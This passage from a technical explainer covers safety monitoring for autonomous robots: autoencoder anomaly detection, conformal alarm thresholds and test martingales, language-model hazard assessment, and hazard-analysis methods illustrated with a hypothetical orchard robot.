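4. Software compared the two images pixel by pixel and averaged the sizes of the differences. This average, the reconstruction error, was the novelty score.

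Training adjusts the network until it redraws normal frames as accurately as possible. Sixteen numbers can't store 4,096 unrelated values, so the network has to rely on features that normal frames share, such as curved walls with lights at regular intervals. An unfamiliar scene lacks those features, so the network usually redraws it badly.

Suppose every normal image has four equally bright pixels, and the network stores only their average. It redraws (5, 5, 5, 5) perfectly, so the score is 0. An image with one dark corner, (5, 5, 5, 1), has an average of 4, so the network redraws it as (4, 4, 4, 4), and the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5. But a completely dark image, (1, 1, 1, 1), also scores 0, even if every training image was bright, because an unfamiliar image gets a low score whenever it is easy to redraw.

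A network that stores too few values redraws even normal scenes badly, while one that stores too many also redraws anomalies well. Mantegazza and colleagues got the best separation between normal scenes and anomalies with about 16 values.

Shrinking a frame can erase small objects, so the researchers also tried cutting 64 × 64 patches from the full-resolution frame and averaging their scores.

### Which anomalies the detector found

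The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that scores frames at random has an AUC of 0.5.

The table lists the AUC for each kind of anomaly. The last column comes from a later classification by Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots*. "Depends" means that they marked the anomaly as both hazardous and harmless.

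| Anomaly | Whole frame, shrunk | Small patches, full resolution | Hazard to the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera defect | 1.00 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Mist | 0.95 | 0.10 | No |
| Wet ceiling | 0.87 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar floor mat | 0.85 | 0.59 | No |
| Hanging roots | 0.76 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Cable on the floor | 0.70 | 0.68 | Depends |
| Person | 0.67 | 0.51 | Depends |
| Cellophane across the corridor | 0.66 | 0.73 | Depends |
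| Puddle | 0.63 | 0.72 | Depends |
| Dust | 0.54 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Tape across the path | 0.48 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Screws on the floor | 0.48 | 0.55 | Depends |
| Hanging cable | 0.44 | 0.60 | No |

The whole-frame detector averaged 0.82 over the three datasets, but its results varied widely. It separated camera defects perfectly, though these included extreme tilts, so this is weak evidence that it would catch the partial glare and fog that Tesla's monitor missed. It did slightly worse than chance on tape, screws and hanging cables.

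Looking at small patches helped with puddles and cellophane but failed with mist. A patch of mist is smooth and therefore easy to redraw, like the completely dark image in the example, so misty frames scored lower than normal ones nine times out of ten.

The detector also ran on board a drone, where it raised an alarm at mist and later at a strip of tape. The tape alarm is surprising because the detector's AUC of 0.48 is no better than chance. Perhaps the tape filled more of the image as the drone approached, but one successful flight is weak evidence either way. Mantegazza and colleagues used an improved detector to make a drone stop and backtrack at a thin tape that its obstacle sensors would have missed. A camera can also reveal hazards with no shape for a depth sensor to measure, such as a puddle or a damp ceiling.

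Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) later improved on the autoencoder in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, using 132,838 corridor frames with 16 kinds of anomaly. Reconstruction error reached an AUC of at most 0.67. A second network, which estimates how common each compressed image is among normal ones, reached 0.73. Also training this network on labelled anomalies raised its AUC to 0.80, and as few as 64 such frames were enough to raise it from 0.73 to 0.75.

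However, this training helped mainly with the kinds of anomaly it included. Detection of other kinds improved only slightly, and only when the training covered more than six kinds. Examples of known anomalies are easy to obtain and worth using, but they add little protection against unanticipated hazards.

### A threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

A reconstruction error has no natural alarm level, because an error that is normal in one tunnel may be unusual in another. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, can set the level. Engineers run the detector on n normal frames that they did not use for training and keep the scores, called calibration scores. For each new frame, the monitor calculates

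p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is at most 0.01.

With n = 199 calibration scores, the denominator is 200, so p is at most 0.01 only if the numerator is 1 or 2. The alarm therefore sounds if at most one calibration score is at least as large as the new one. If the new frame is normal and resembles the calibration frames, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so the probability that it lands in the top two and sets off a false alarm is 2/200, or 1 per cent. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores. With fewer than 99 calibration scores, p can never be as low as 0.01, so the alarm will never sound.

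The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. If the 199 frames happen to include no very high scores, the alarm level will be too low. About one in 11 calibration sets of this size gives a monitor whose true false-alarm rate is above 2 per cent.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can be too high. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the monitor would raise about 360 false alarms an hour. To reduce this to one an hour, engineers would have to set the alarm threshold at p = 1/36,000, which requires at least 35,999 calibration scores. They could record that many frames in an hour, but successive frames are nearly identical, so the recording would contain far fewer than 35,999 distinct scenes.

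Counting missions is often better than counting frames. Engineers can take the highest score from each of 99 normal missions and sound the alarm only when a new score exceeds all 99. At most 1 per cent of normal missions will then have a false alarm, as long as they resemble the earlier ones. With only 19 earlier missions, the limit rises to 5 per cent.

These detectors can raise many false alarms when new data do not resemble the calibration data. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) scored camera images from simulated driving and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores. This method does not use the conformal formula, but it also assumes that new data resemble the calibration data. The false-alarm rate was 5 per cent, as intended, but rose to 57 per cent when the calibration images came only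 from routes without anomalies. The detector was flagging slight, harmless visual differences on the new routes. The robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* had similar trouble in 2026, when several conditions drifted at once.

The guarantee also doesn't cover missed hazards, because the formula uses no hazardous frames. A detector that scored every frame at random would still meet the guarantee, but it would flag only 1 per cent of hazards.

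The next table gives rough estimates, based on the AUC, of how many anomalous frames a better detector would flag. The estimates assume that normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

| AUC | Example from the whole-frame detector | Anomalous frames flagged at 1 per cent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Mist | 50 per cent |
| 0.87 | Wet ceiling | 23 per cent |
| 0.67 | Person | 4 per cent |
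| 0.50 | (random scores) | 1 per cent |

A hazard usually stays in view for many frames, which gives the detector more chances to detect it. But consecutive frames look alike, so a detector that misses the hazard in one will often miss it in the next.

### Betting on successive p-values

Dust that slowly settles on a lens may raise every score a little without pushing any single frame over the threshold. A conformal test martingale can accumulate this weak evidence by placing imaginary bets. (A martingale is a fair game, in which a player's expected capital after the next bet equals the capital now.)

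If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it, for each new p-value, by

f(p) = 1 / (2√p)

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. The average of f(p) over evenly spread p-values is exactly 1, so the game is fair. In a fair game that starts with a capital of 1, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. If the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, it therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm over its whole life.

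Here is an invented run of ten frames from a camera whose lens is getting dusty:

| Frame | p | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 11 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 14 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 1.77 | 25 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 23 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 58 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 2.04 | 117 |

Every p-value is above 0.01, so the single-frame rule raises no alarm, but the capital passes 100 on the tenth frame. The cumulative sum test described earlier also adds up small deviations. It requires the normal mean and scatter, whereas this method requires only the ranking of the scores.

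The lifetime guarantee requires the monitor to add each new score to the calibration set before it tests the next frame. After a lasting change, the set gradually fills with the new, higher scores, and the p-values return to normal. If the capital hasn't reached 100 by then, it may never reach it.

A long healthy period also makes the monitor slow to detect a hazard. The capital typically shrinks by about 18 per cent per normal frame, so after 100 frames only a few billionths are left. A run of p-values of 0.1 would then take more than 50 frames to trigger the alarm, compared with 11 from a fresh start. Engineers can speed up detection by resetting the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but the monitor will then eventually raise a false alarm.

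As with the cumulative sum, similar readings in a row make the monitor count the same evidence many times. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, explain why this is common in robotics. Engineers train on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but a car on one trip probably meets only one kind. According to the paper, detecting harmful changes with a guarantee is a largely open problem unless the inputs are independent. Betting once a minute or once a mission reduces the dependence but delays the alarm.

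### Unfamiliar scenes can be safe, and familiar ones dangerous

The main objection to novelty detectors is that they measure unfamiliarity rather than danger. The whole-frame detector gave mist and unfamiliar floor mats some of its highest scores, although its developers later classed both as harmless. It scored dust and tape near chance, but both can bring down a drone. Whether an anomaly matters also depends on the robot. Mantegazza and colleagues point out that screws on the floor could puncture inflated tyres but are irrelevant to a drone.

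Familiar things can be dangerous in an unusual combination. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Teslas that braked dangerously for pictures of stop signs on roadside billboards. Stop signs and billboards are both common, so a novelty detector may not flag an image that contains them. The car's object detector had arguably worked correctly, because the billboard did show a stop sign, but the car should not have braked for it.

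Mantegazza and colleagues answer the first half of the objection by arguing that a robot should avoid unfamiliar things, as many animals do, if a failure would be far worse than a detour. If a crash is as bad as 50 aborted flights, turning back at every alarm is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 50 would otherwise have ended in a crash. This argument is good for a drone alone in a tunnel but much weaker for a robotaxi, which can block a street or strand its passenger when it stops. It also doesn't help with the billboard, because a detector that classifies the scene as normal raises no alarm.

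Another reply is to judge unfamiliar input by its effect on the task. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone misses an unfamiliar bird far away, which matters less than missing a nearby tree. The drone could, for instance, plan its route twice, once treating an uncertain object as solid and once ignoring it, and fly on if the two routes match. This would remove many false alarms, but it works only if the software rates the object as uncertain. In the billboard example, the car's software could have identified a stop sign with high confidence.

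### Asking a language model whether a scene is hazardous

People see at once that a stop sign on a billboard doesn't apply to them. Large language models are trained on a lot of text about situations like this, so researchers have tried using them as monitors.

Elhafsi and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a short description, such as a traffic light on a truck. They then prompted an OpenAI language model to reason step by step about whether anything in the scene could confuse the car. The model detected 92 per cent of 50 anomalies. A conventional detector that measured the object detector's uncertainty found 30 per cent, and another that measured how unusual the image looked found 48 per cent.

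The language model also raised an alarm in 22 per cent of the checks in which no anomaly was visible. At two checks a second, that is almost 1,600 false alarms an hour.

The scoring was also lenient, because one alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection. A monitor that raised alarms at random in 22 per cent of checks would be credited with detecting 92 per cent of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. But the detector of unusual images had nearly the same false-alarm rate, 21 per cent, and found only about half as many anomalies, so the scoring alone is unlikely to explain the language model's lead.

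Most of the errors came from the descriptions. The object detector sometimes reported a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When given correct descriptions, the language model found every anomaly, and false alarms fell to 8 per cent.

In a different test, the monitors had to detect mistakes by the car's object detector. The language model caught only 9 per cent of them, while the uncertainty-based detector caught 80 per cent. Both raised false alarms in over 40 per cent of cases, so neither would be usable at that setting. The result is still a good reason to combine the two kinds of monitor.

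Elhafsi and colleagues also compared a language model with an autoencoder on a simulated robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls. They added objects that could pass for a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86 per cent of these scenes and the autoencoder 51 per cent. With clearly different objects, which should not have triggered an alarm, the rates were 16 and 24 per cent. The language model still predicted the arm's failures poorly, partly because the arm failed about 30 per cent of the time even with no extra object.

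#### Buying time for a slow answer

Sinha and colleagues found that a drone's computer waited an average of 19 seconds for GPT-4 to reason step by step and return an answer over the internet. Their system therefore checks for novelty first. A small language model turns each scene description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and software compares it with embeddings from earlier normal operation. Together with object detection, this takes about 0.05 seconds. Only an unfamiliar scene triggers the slow model, which then decides whether the anomaly matters.

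In one flight, the drone came across a keyboard on the ground, an object it had never seen. The fast check raised an alarm, the slow model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed as planned. In a larger test, GPT-4 assessed written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi and called for a safety response in 89 per cent of the dangerous cases and 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

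While it waits, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach each of its emergency landing sites, which usually makes it slow down. In 500 simulated scenarios, it always reached the site that the language model chose, while a drone that started planning only after detecting the danger did so in 15 per cent of them.

The simulation allowed at most 1.5 seconds for an answer, in which a drone at 2.5 m/s travels less than 4 m. It would travel 47 m in the 19 seconds the slower model took. The real flights used the faster GPT-3.5, which took about three seconds. A drone that can hover may be able to wait even 19 seconds, but a car at 30 m/s would travel 570 m in that time.

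#### Preparing the answers in advance

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does its slow reasoning before an emergency. During normal operation, a large model lists ways the robot could come to harm at the site, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". Software then compares each new scene description with these failure modes, using a conformal method to set a threshold for each mode from descriptions of safe scenes. One comparison takes about 0.01 seconds. The robot uses the comparisons to find a safe place to go, but another monitor still has to raise the initial alarm.

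The researchers tested the comparisons on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, where a ladder was safe but a person on a ladder was not. They tried three embedding models and also asked three large models directly whether each scene was safe.

| Method | Unsafe scenes detected | Safe scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes, Qwen2 embeddings | 82 per cent | 2 per cent |
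| Failure modes, Voyage AI embeddings | 59 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Failure modes, OpenAI embeddings | 51 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Asking o3-mini | 95 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Asking o4-mini | 100 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Asking GPT-4o | 89 per cent | 60 per cent |

Asking a large model directly caught more hazards than the best embedding model but raised far more false alarms. The embedding model was faster, but it missed almost one unsafe scene in five. It also did the worst of the three on simulated boat and car scenes, so engineers can't assume that a model that works well at one site will work well at the next.

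Each failure mode has its own threshold, so false alarms can add up. If engineers allow a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each of ten modes, up to 10 per cent of safe scenes may trigger at least one alarm. Longer lists of failure modes generally improved accuracy in tests with up to 50 modes. Broad categories such as "High Temperature" can cover hazards that no engineer would have listed individually, but the method can miss a hazard that resembles nothing on the list.

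*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) prompts a language model to classify a scene as hazardous, as a conflict such as a navigation problem, or as clear. Depending on the answer, the robot then reports the scene, avoids it or carries on. In a manually steered test over 5.76 m, the robot made 15 sudden stops with the monitor and 19 without it. Over such a short distance, that difference could easily be due to chance.

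The language models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well be faster and more accurate, but they can't supply information that the camera didn't capture. In their 2026 survey, Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. Spirit's photographs of the crust at Troy had the same limitation. Gao and colleagues suggest that a robot can learn more by acting, for example by gently pushing an object. For a rover on doubtful ground, this could mean pressing one wheel into the soil and measuring how far it sinks before driving on.

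## How designers choose what to monitor

With a novelty detector, engineers don't have to name every hazard, but they still have to choose which sensors a robot carries and which quantities its monitors check. They can start from a list of hazards, the assumptions behind the design, the robot's plan, or the equations that link its measurements. Each starting point leads to checks that the others tend to miss.

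The main example here is a hypothetical 400 kg orchard robot that drives between rows of apple trees, collects full crates from the pickers and carries them to a shed.

### Starting from a list of hazards

The most familiar method is failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers go through the components, write down how each could fail and what would happen next, and look for a measurement that would reveal the failure. For the orchard robot, the list might include a stuck brake, a broken motor cable and a dead camera. The method is good at finding broken parts but misses accidents in which every part works. For example, ispace's lunar lander crashed even though its rangefinder and filter both worked as designed.

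Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to cover such accidents. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw the loops in which a controller sends commands and receives feedback. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- the controller doesn't give the command when it is needed
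- it gives the command when doing so is dangerous
- it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it ends the command too soon or continues it for too long.

They then look for circumstances that could make the controller behave that way, including a false belief about its surroundings.

On Amazon's delivery drone, the command to cut power to the propellers is dangerous whenever the drone is in the air. Analysts can see this without foreseeing false lidar readings, and it suggests that the software should have an independent measurement of ground contact before it cuts the power. On the lander, the dangerous decision was to discard correct rangefinder readings. Analysts would have had to think of reasons why a working rangefinder's readings might differ from the prediction, such as a cliff, which seems obvious, though perhaps only in hindsight.

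An analysis that starts from the machine and its job can still leave out much of the surroundings. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues ran into this problem at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory (*Environmental Hazard Analysis*, 2014). In six sessions in 2011, they analysed a proposed robot waiter that would fetch drinks. They went through its tasks with a standard set of guidewords, prompts such as "omission", "late" and "subtle" (a value that is wrong but plausible). For picking up a drink, they found that the arm could drive into the table and the gripper could let the cup slip.

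The guidewords worked well for identifying internal errors, but the only outside objects they brought up were those involved in the robot's job. If a robot crosses a room too fast, the harm depends mostly on what it hits, since a chair only falls over but a child may be badly hurt. The team found the same gap in a published analysis of a robotic walking aid that could drive across a room to its user. That analysis listed no hazards from anything else in the room.

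Dogramadzi and colleagues therefore devised a survey of the surroundings, which analysts do before they look for internal failures. The table lists its categories, with examples for the orchard.

| Category | Subdivisions | Possible examples in the orchard |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the surroundings | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else | Wet grass, a drainage ditch, low sun |
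| Obstacles and simple objects | Point-like, linear, flat or solid; solid objects can be fixed, movable or moving | A sprinkler head, a hose, a fallen net, a ladder |
| Agents | Automatic machines, other robots, animals, people | A robot mower, a dog, a visiting child |

These categories are simple, but the distinction between fixed and movable objects mattered for Curiosity's wheels. A survey with this prompt might have led someone to ask what a fixed rock does to a wheel, though it would not have answered the question.

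The categories cover everything only in the abstract, so analysts still have to think of specific hazards. In the first trials, Dogramadzi and colleagues had trouble applying the method to a search-and-rescue robot because nobody on the team knew enough about rescue work. For a robot guide in a care home, one student drew up the list by brainstorming instead of visiting a home. The list is varied and includes spilt beads, carpet edges and children who play with the robot. However, none of the trials was a complete analysis, so we can't tell from them how many hazards the method misses.

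The work also grows quickly with the number of tasks and features. For a robot with five tasks and 40 features in its surroundings, designers have 200 combinations to examine. With 20 tasks and 400 features, they have 8,000. Checking for hazards that arise from two features together takes even more work, because 40 features form 780 pairs. Dogramadzi and colleagues expect that designers of more sophisticated robots won't be able to do all this by hand, and that the robots will have to recognise and assess new features themselves.

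Even with a complete hazard list, engineers still have to find a quantity to monitor for each hazard that changes early enough, which may be a precursor such as the weather. For the drainage ditch, it could be the distance to the ditch on a map, or a laser measurement of the ground ahead. The map won't show a ditch dug after it was made, and tall grass can hide the edge from the laser.

### Writing down what has to stay true

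Engineers can also list the conditions that must hold for the design to be safe. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) argues that many accidents happen because an assumption behind the design was wrong from the start or became wrong later. A leading indicator, a warning sign that comes before an accident, should therefore show whether a particular assumption still holds. She recommends choosing which assumptions to monitor by whether they could plausibly fail and what would happen if they did, rather than by how likely they are to fail, because people are poor at estimating that likelihood.

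Engineers can try to keep an assumption true, for instance by fencing the orchard to keep children out. They can prepare for its failure by limiting the robot's speed, so that a collision does less harm. Or they can agree in advance on events, which Leveson calls signposts, that will make them re-examine it. A signpost might have saved ispace's lander, whose altitude filter assumed fairly gentle terrain along the whole route. If the team had recorded that assumption and agreed to re-examine it after any change of landing site, the move to Atlas Crater would have triggered a review.

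*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* turns this idea into something close to a form. For every condition that a monitor checks, engineers should specify the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. For the orchard robot, three entries could look like this:

| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Responsible |
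|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wheels grip the ground | Wheel distance compared with camera distance, every metre | 20 per cent difference | Stop within one metre | Operator decides on the route |
| The robot can stop within 1.5 m | Braking test every morning | 1.2 m | Half speed from the first trip until someone repairs the brakes | Mechanic |
| Only trained workers enter the rows | Gate camera, continuously | One unknown person | Stop before the person reaches the row | Farm manager |

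The deadline affects which responses are adequate. If the entry for an unknown person listed only "notify the manager", a robot moving at 1 m/s could travel 60 m during a one-minute phone call. The robot therefore has to stop by itself, and the manager decides when it may continue.

The form should also cover failures of the monitor. The survey lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts. A gate camera that has lost its network connection sends no alarm, and neither does one that sees nobody. The robot can tell the two apart if the camera sends it a short message every second, and it can stop when, say, three in a row fail to arrive. This adds false alarms when the network is slow. According to the survey, the most urgent protection should stay on the robot itself so that it still works when a remote service fails.

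Assumptions also have to be specific. According to the survey, a label such as "indoor operation" is too broad because it leaves out the tools, loads, surfaces and people that affect the risk. A robot that passed its tests with one gripper may not be safe with another. The survey therefore recommends checking conditions before each task, after which software can allow the task, restrict it, refuse it or refer it to a person. If the farm replaces its 20 kg crates with 40 kg ones, the orchard robot might have to drive more slowly until someone repeats the braking test.

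Listing assumptions misses the ones people don't know they are making. Ingenuity's designers knew that its navigation relied on flat, pebbly ground, so they could have checked that assumption by counting the visual features along each planned route. Opportunity's drivers were in a harder position because they had crossed so many ripples that crossing another hardly seemed to involve an assumption.

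### Taking checks from the robot's plan

A robot that plans its own actions can generate some expectations automatically, because the planner already stores what each action requires and what it should achieve. Suppose the orchard robot has to bring a crate to the shed and keep sheep out of the orchard. It plans to close the gate, drive to row 12, load the crate and drive to the shed. While it loads the crate, the wind blows the gate open.

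If the robot checks only the result of its last action, it confirms that the crate is on board and drives on. It could instead check every fact in its world model, including the positions of the ladder in row 3 and the tractor beside the shed. It would detect the gate, but it would also spend time on irrelevant checks and raise an alarm whenever someone moved the tractor.

A compromise is to accumulate the effects of the plan so far. After each action, the software updates the set of facts E that it expects to hold:

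E_new = (E without the facts that the action undoes) + the facts that the action makes true

After the robot loads the crate, E contains "gate closed", "robot at row 12" and "crate on board". The robot detects the open gate and ignores the tractor. When it drives to the shed, "robot at shed" replaces "robot at row 12" in E.

The software can also work backwards from the goal. It starts with a list of the goal's conditions and goes through the remaining actions in reverse, removing what each will achieve and adding what it requires. This produces the shortest list of checks for the current plan, but the list may become wrong as soon as the robot changes plan. The accumulated effects remain useful after a change of plan, although some may no longer matter.

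In goal-driven autonomy (GDA), software can change its goals when something unexpected happens. Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila, in *Raising Expectations in GDA Agents Acting in Dynamic Environments*, used hierarchical plans to check a plan's overall course without checking the complete state. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, then measured the resources that different checks require.

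The experiments used two simulated worlds with 1,000 random scenarios each. In one, a robot on Mars had to switch on beacons and light flares and fires to make a signal, but any of these could go out later. The robot could sense its own square and the four adjacent ones without penalty, but each check on an object further away carried a penalty of one unit. In the other world, a robot built a tower of ten blocks while unseen players added and removed blocks. It could see the top two blocks of each tower without penalty, but checking the rest carried a penalty.

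In the first experiment, each robot stopped as soon as it believed it had reached its goal. Some robots checked only whether the next action was possible, and others also checked whether it had worked. Both groups missed most of their goals because they didn't notice when something they had achieved earlier was undone. Robots that checked the accumulated effects of their actions reached every goal. Robots that checked everything they believed also reached every goal, but they had to do much more sensing.

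In the second experiment, the worlds changed faster. Each robot also checked that it had achieved its goal before stopping, and continued if it hadn't. All the robots reached every goal, so they differed in how much sensing they did. The table shows this as an average percentage of the maximum possible.

| What the robot checked | Signal world | Tower world |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the next action was possible | 15.1 | 13.3 |
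| Also whether each action had worked | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| Accumulated effects, after every action | 9.6 | 20.4 |
| Accumulated effects, every 2 actions | 5.1 | 11.5 |
| Accumulated effects, every 5 actions | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Accumulated effects, every 10 actions | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Accumulated effects, every 20 actions | 7.3 | 8.1 |

Checking every five actions used the fewest resources in both worlds. Robots that checked more often spent resources on many checks that found nothing. With less frequent checks, robots more often misclassified their task as finished, and each failed verification required more sensing.

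In the tower column, the comparison depends on how sensing is summarized. By average percentage, robots that checked accumulated effects after every action used more sensing than robots that never checked them. But when Dannenhauer and colleagues added up the sensing over all scenarios, the robots without such checks had used more, because they needed an extreme amount in a few scenarios. An operator who fears rare disasters should give more weight to the total.

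Checking every five actions is also not a general rule. In the signal world, beacons, flares and fires each had a 35 per cent chance of a failure per action, and few orchards change that fast. Dannenhauer and colleagues suspect that faster-changing surroundings require more frequent checks, but they did not test this. They also counted only the resources used for sensing, not the damage that can occur between checks. If sheep can eat the young trees in the time the robot takes to perform five actions, the loss outweighs the savings from checking less often.

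Simpler checks are still in use. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) describes a simulated rescue boat that compares the result of its latest action with the expected effects. Waves can knock rescued people overboard on the way back, but the boat detects the loss only when it delivers fewer people than expected. It then returns to the area it surveyed last. If the boat had a sensor to count the people on board, checking the accumulated effects of its actions after every move would reveal the loss much sooner.

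Real measurements rarely match a plan exactly. Dannenhauer and colleagues mention an underwater vehicle whose software predicted upper and lower bounds for quantities such as speed, so that small, harmless differences didn't trigger a change of goal.

Checks based on a plan miss harm that doesn't affect the task, because a plan contains only what matters for completing it. Curiosity could reach every planned waypoint while its wheels tore. A check also has to measure whether an action had its intended effect. Counting wheel turns would have wrongly confirmed Opportunity's drive at Purgatory, where the wheels kept turning after the rover got stuck.

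### Using disagreements to identify a fault

The orchard robot estimates how far it has travelled in three ways. It counts wheel turns, tracks the ground with a camera, and uses a satellite receiver with correction signals that make it accurate to a few centimetres. If x is the true distance, the estimates are

w = x + error from wheel slip

c = x + error from the camera

s = x + error from the satellite fix

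Nobody knows x, but subtracting one estimate from another cancels it. The differences w − c, w − s and c − s should all be close to zero, and each contains only the errors of its two estimates. The pattern of differences, which engineers call a fault signature, therefore points to a fault. In the table, the wheels have turned far enough to cover 10 m.

| Situation | w | c | s | w − c | w − s | c − s |
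|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All is well | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The wheels slip by 20 per cent | 10 m | 8 m | 8 m | 2 m | 2 m | 0 |
| There is dirt on the lens | 10 m | 7 m | 10 m | 3 m | 0 | −3 m |
| The satellite fix is wrong | 10 m | 10 m | 14 m | 0 | −4 m | −4 m |
| A motor is wearing out | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dirt stays in the same place in every image, so software that tracks some of it underestimates how far the robot has moved.

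If trees block the satellite signal, the robot can only compare its wheel and camera readings (w − c). Suppose the wheels indicate 10 m and the camera 8 m. The robot may have slipped and travelled 8 m, or it may have travelled 10 m with a dirty lens. It should trust the camera in the first case and the wheels in the second. It can find out which happened by driving a few metres on a firm path, if it can still reach one. The difference between the readings should disappear there if the wheels were slipping, but it will remain if the lens is dirty.

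Designers can work out what a sensor would add before they buy it or anyone builds the robot. They list the unknowns and faults in each equation, then look for combinations of equations that eliminate the unknowns. Three equations with one unknown, such as those for readings w, c and s of the same quantity, give two independent checks, w − c and c − s. The third difference, w − s, is the sum of the other two, so it adds no independent check. Two equations give only one check, which can't distinguish between two faults that both affect it.

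None of the three equations includes motor wear, so comparing positions will not reveal it. The robot has to measure something else, such as the energy it uses per metre. Suppose it normally needs 400 J per metre on level ground. A worn motor might raise this to 480 J while all the position estimates still agree, and that combination distinguishes wear from the other faults in the table.

Engineers also have to choose which distance to use when calculating energy per metre. If the wheels slip by 20 per cent and use as much energy per turn as before, the robot uses 4,000 J to travel 8 m, or 500 J per metre. If the software instead divides by the 10 m calculated from wheel rotation, the result is still 400 J per metre and doesn't show the wasted energy.

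A fault missing from the table can have the same signature as a listed one. If a soft tyre reduces the wheel's effective radius from 20 to 19 cm, the robot travels 9.5 m when the wheels count 10 m. Both wheel comparisons are off by 0.5 m, as they would be with 5 per cent slip. The monitor has still detected something unanticipated, which is valuable, but the robot may treat the fault as slip and avoid a firm row when the tyre needs air.

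Two faults at once can be more misleading than one. Suppose the robot has moved 8 m, but the wheels slip by 2 m and the satellite fix is 2 m too far ahead. The wheels and the satellite receiver then both give 10 m, and the camera's correct estimate of 8 m looks like the result of a dirty lens. Such a coincidence should be rare if the faults are unrelated, but mud can make the wheels slip and splash the lens at the same moment. All three estimates then usually disagree with one another, and the robot should stop instead of trying to identify a single fault.

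### Broad checks or specific ones?

Some of these checks respond to one hazard, while others respond to general signs of trouble. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou, 2022) proposes general signs modelled on the pulse and temperature readings that hospitals use to decide which patients need help first. The five "vitals" for a wheeled robot are progress towards its goal, sudden vertical jolts, growing disagreement between position estimates, speed, and noise in the laser scanner.

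Software converts each vital into a probability that the robot is in trouble. If the disagreement between position estimates keeps changing, for example, that probability rises by 0.2 every second and reaches 1 after five seconds. The software also combines the vitals into one health score. Ramesh and colleagues chose the values from preliminary experiments and earlier work, and say engineers must adjust them for other robots.

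| Broad check | Problems it might reveal in the orchard | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the goal | A blocked row, a wheel in a hole | A necessary detour looks like a failure |
| Energy per metre | A worn motor, netting around an axle | A slope or a heavy load also raises it |
| Disagreement between estimates | Slip, a dirty lens, a soft tyre | Two estimates can be wrong in the same way |
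| Human interventions | Anything that makes people step in | The number falls when people stop paying attention |

Progress is hard to define. Ramesh and colleagues use the straight-line distance to the goal, which requires few assumptions about the task. But if the orchard robot is heading for a shed behind the next row of trees, it first has to drive away from the shed to reach the end of its own row. For such cases, they suggest measuring the remaining distance along the route, but the robot then has to know the route.

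Designers need to correct energy per metre for slope, just as they need to correct the drive motor's expected temperature for the weather. For a 400 kg robot, a slope of 3 per cent adds 400 × 9.8 × 0.03 ≈ 118 J per metre, more than the worn motor added.

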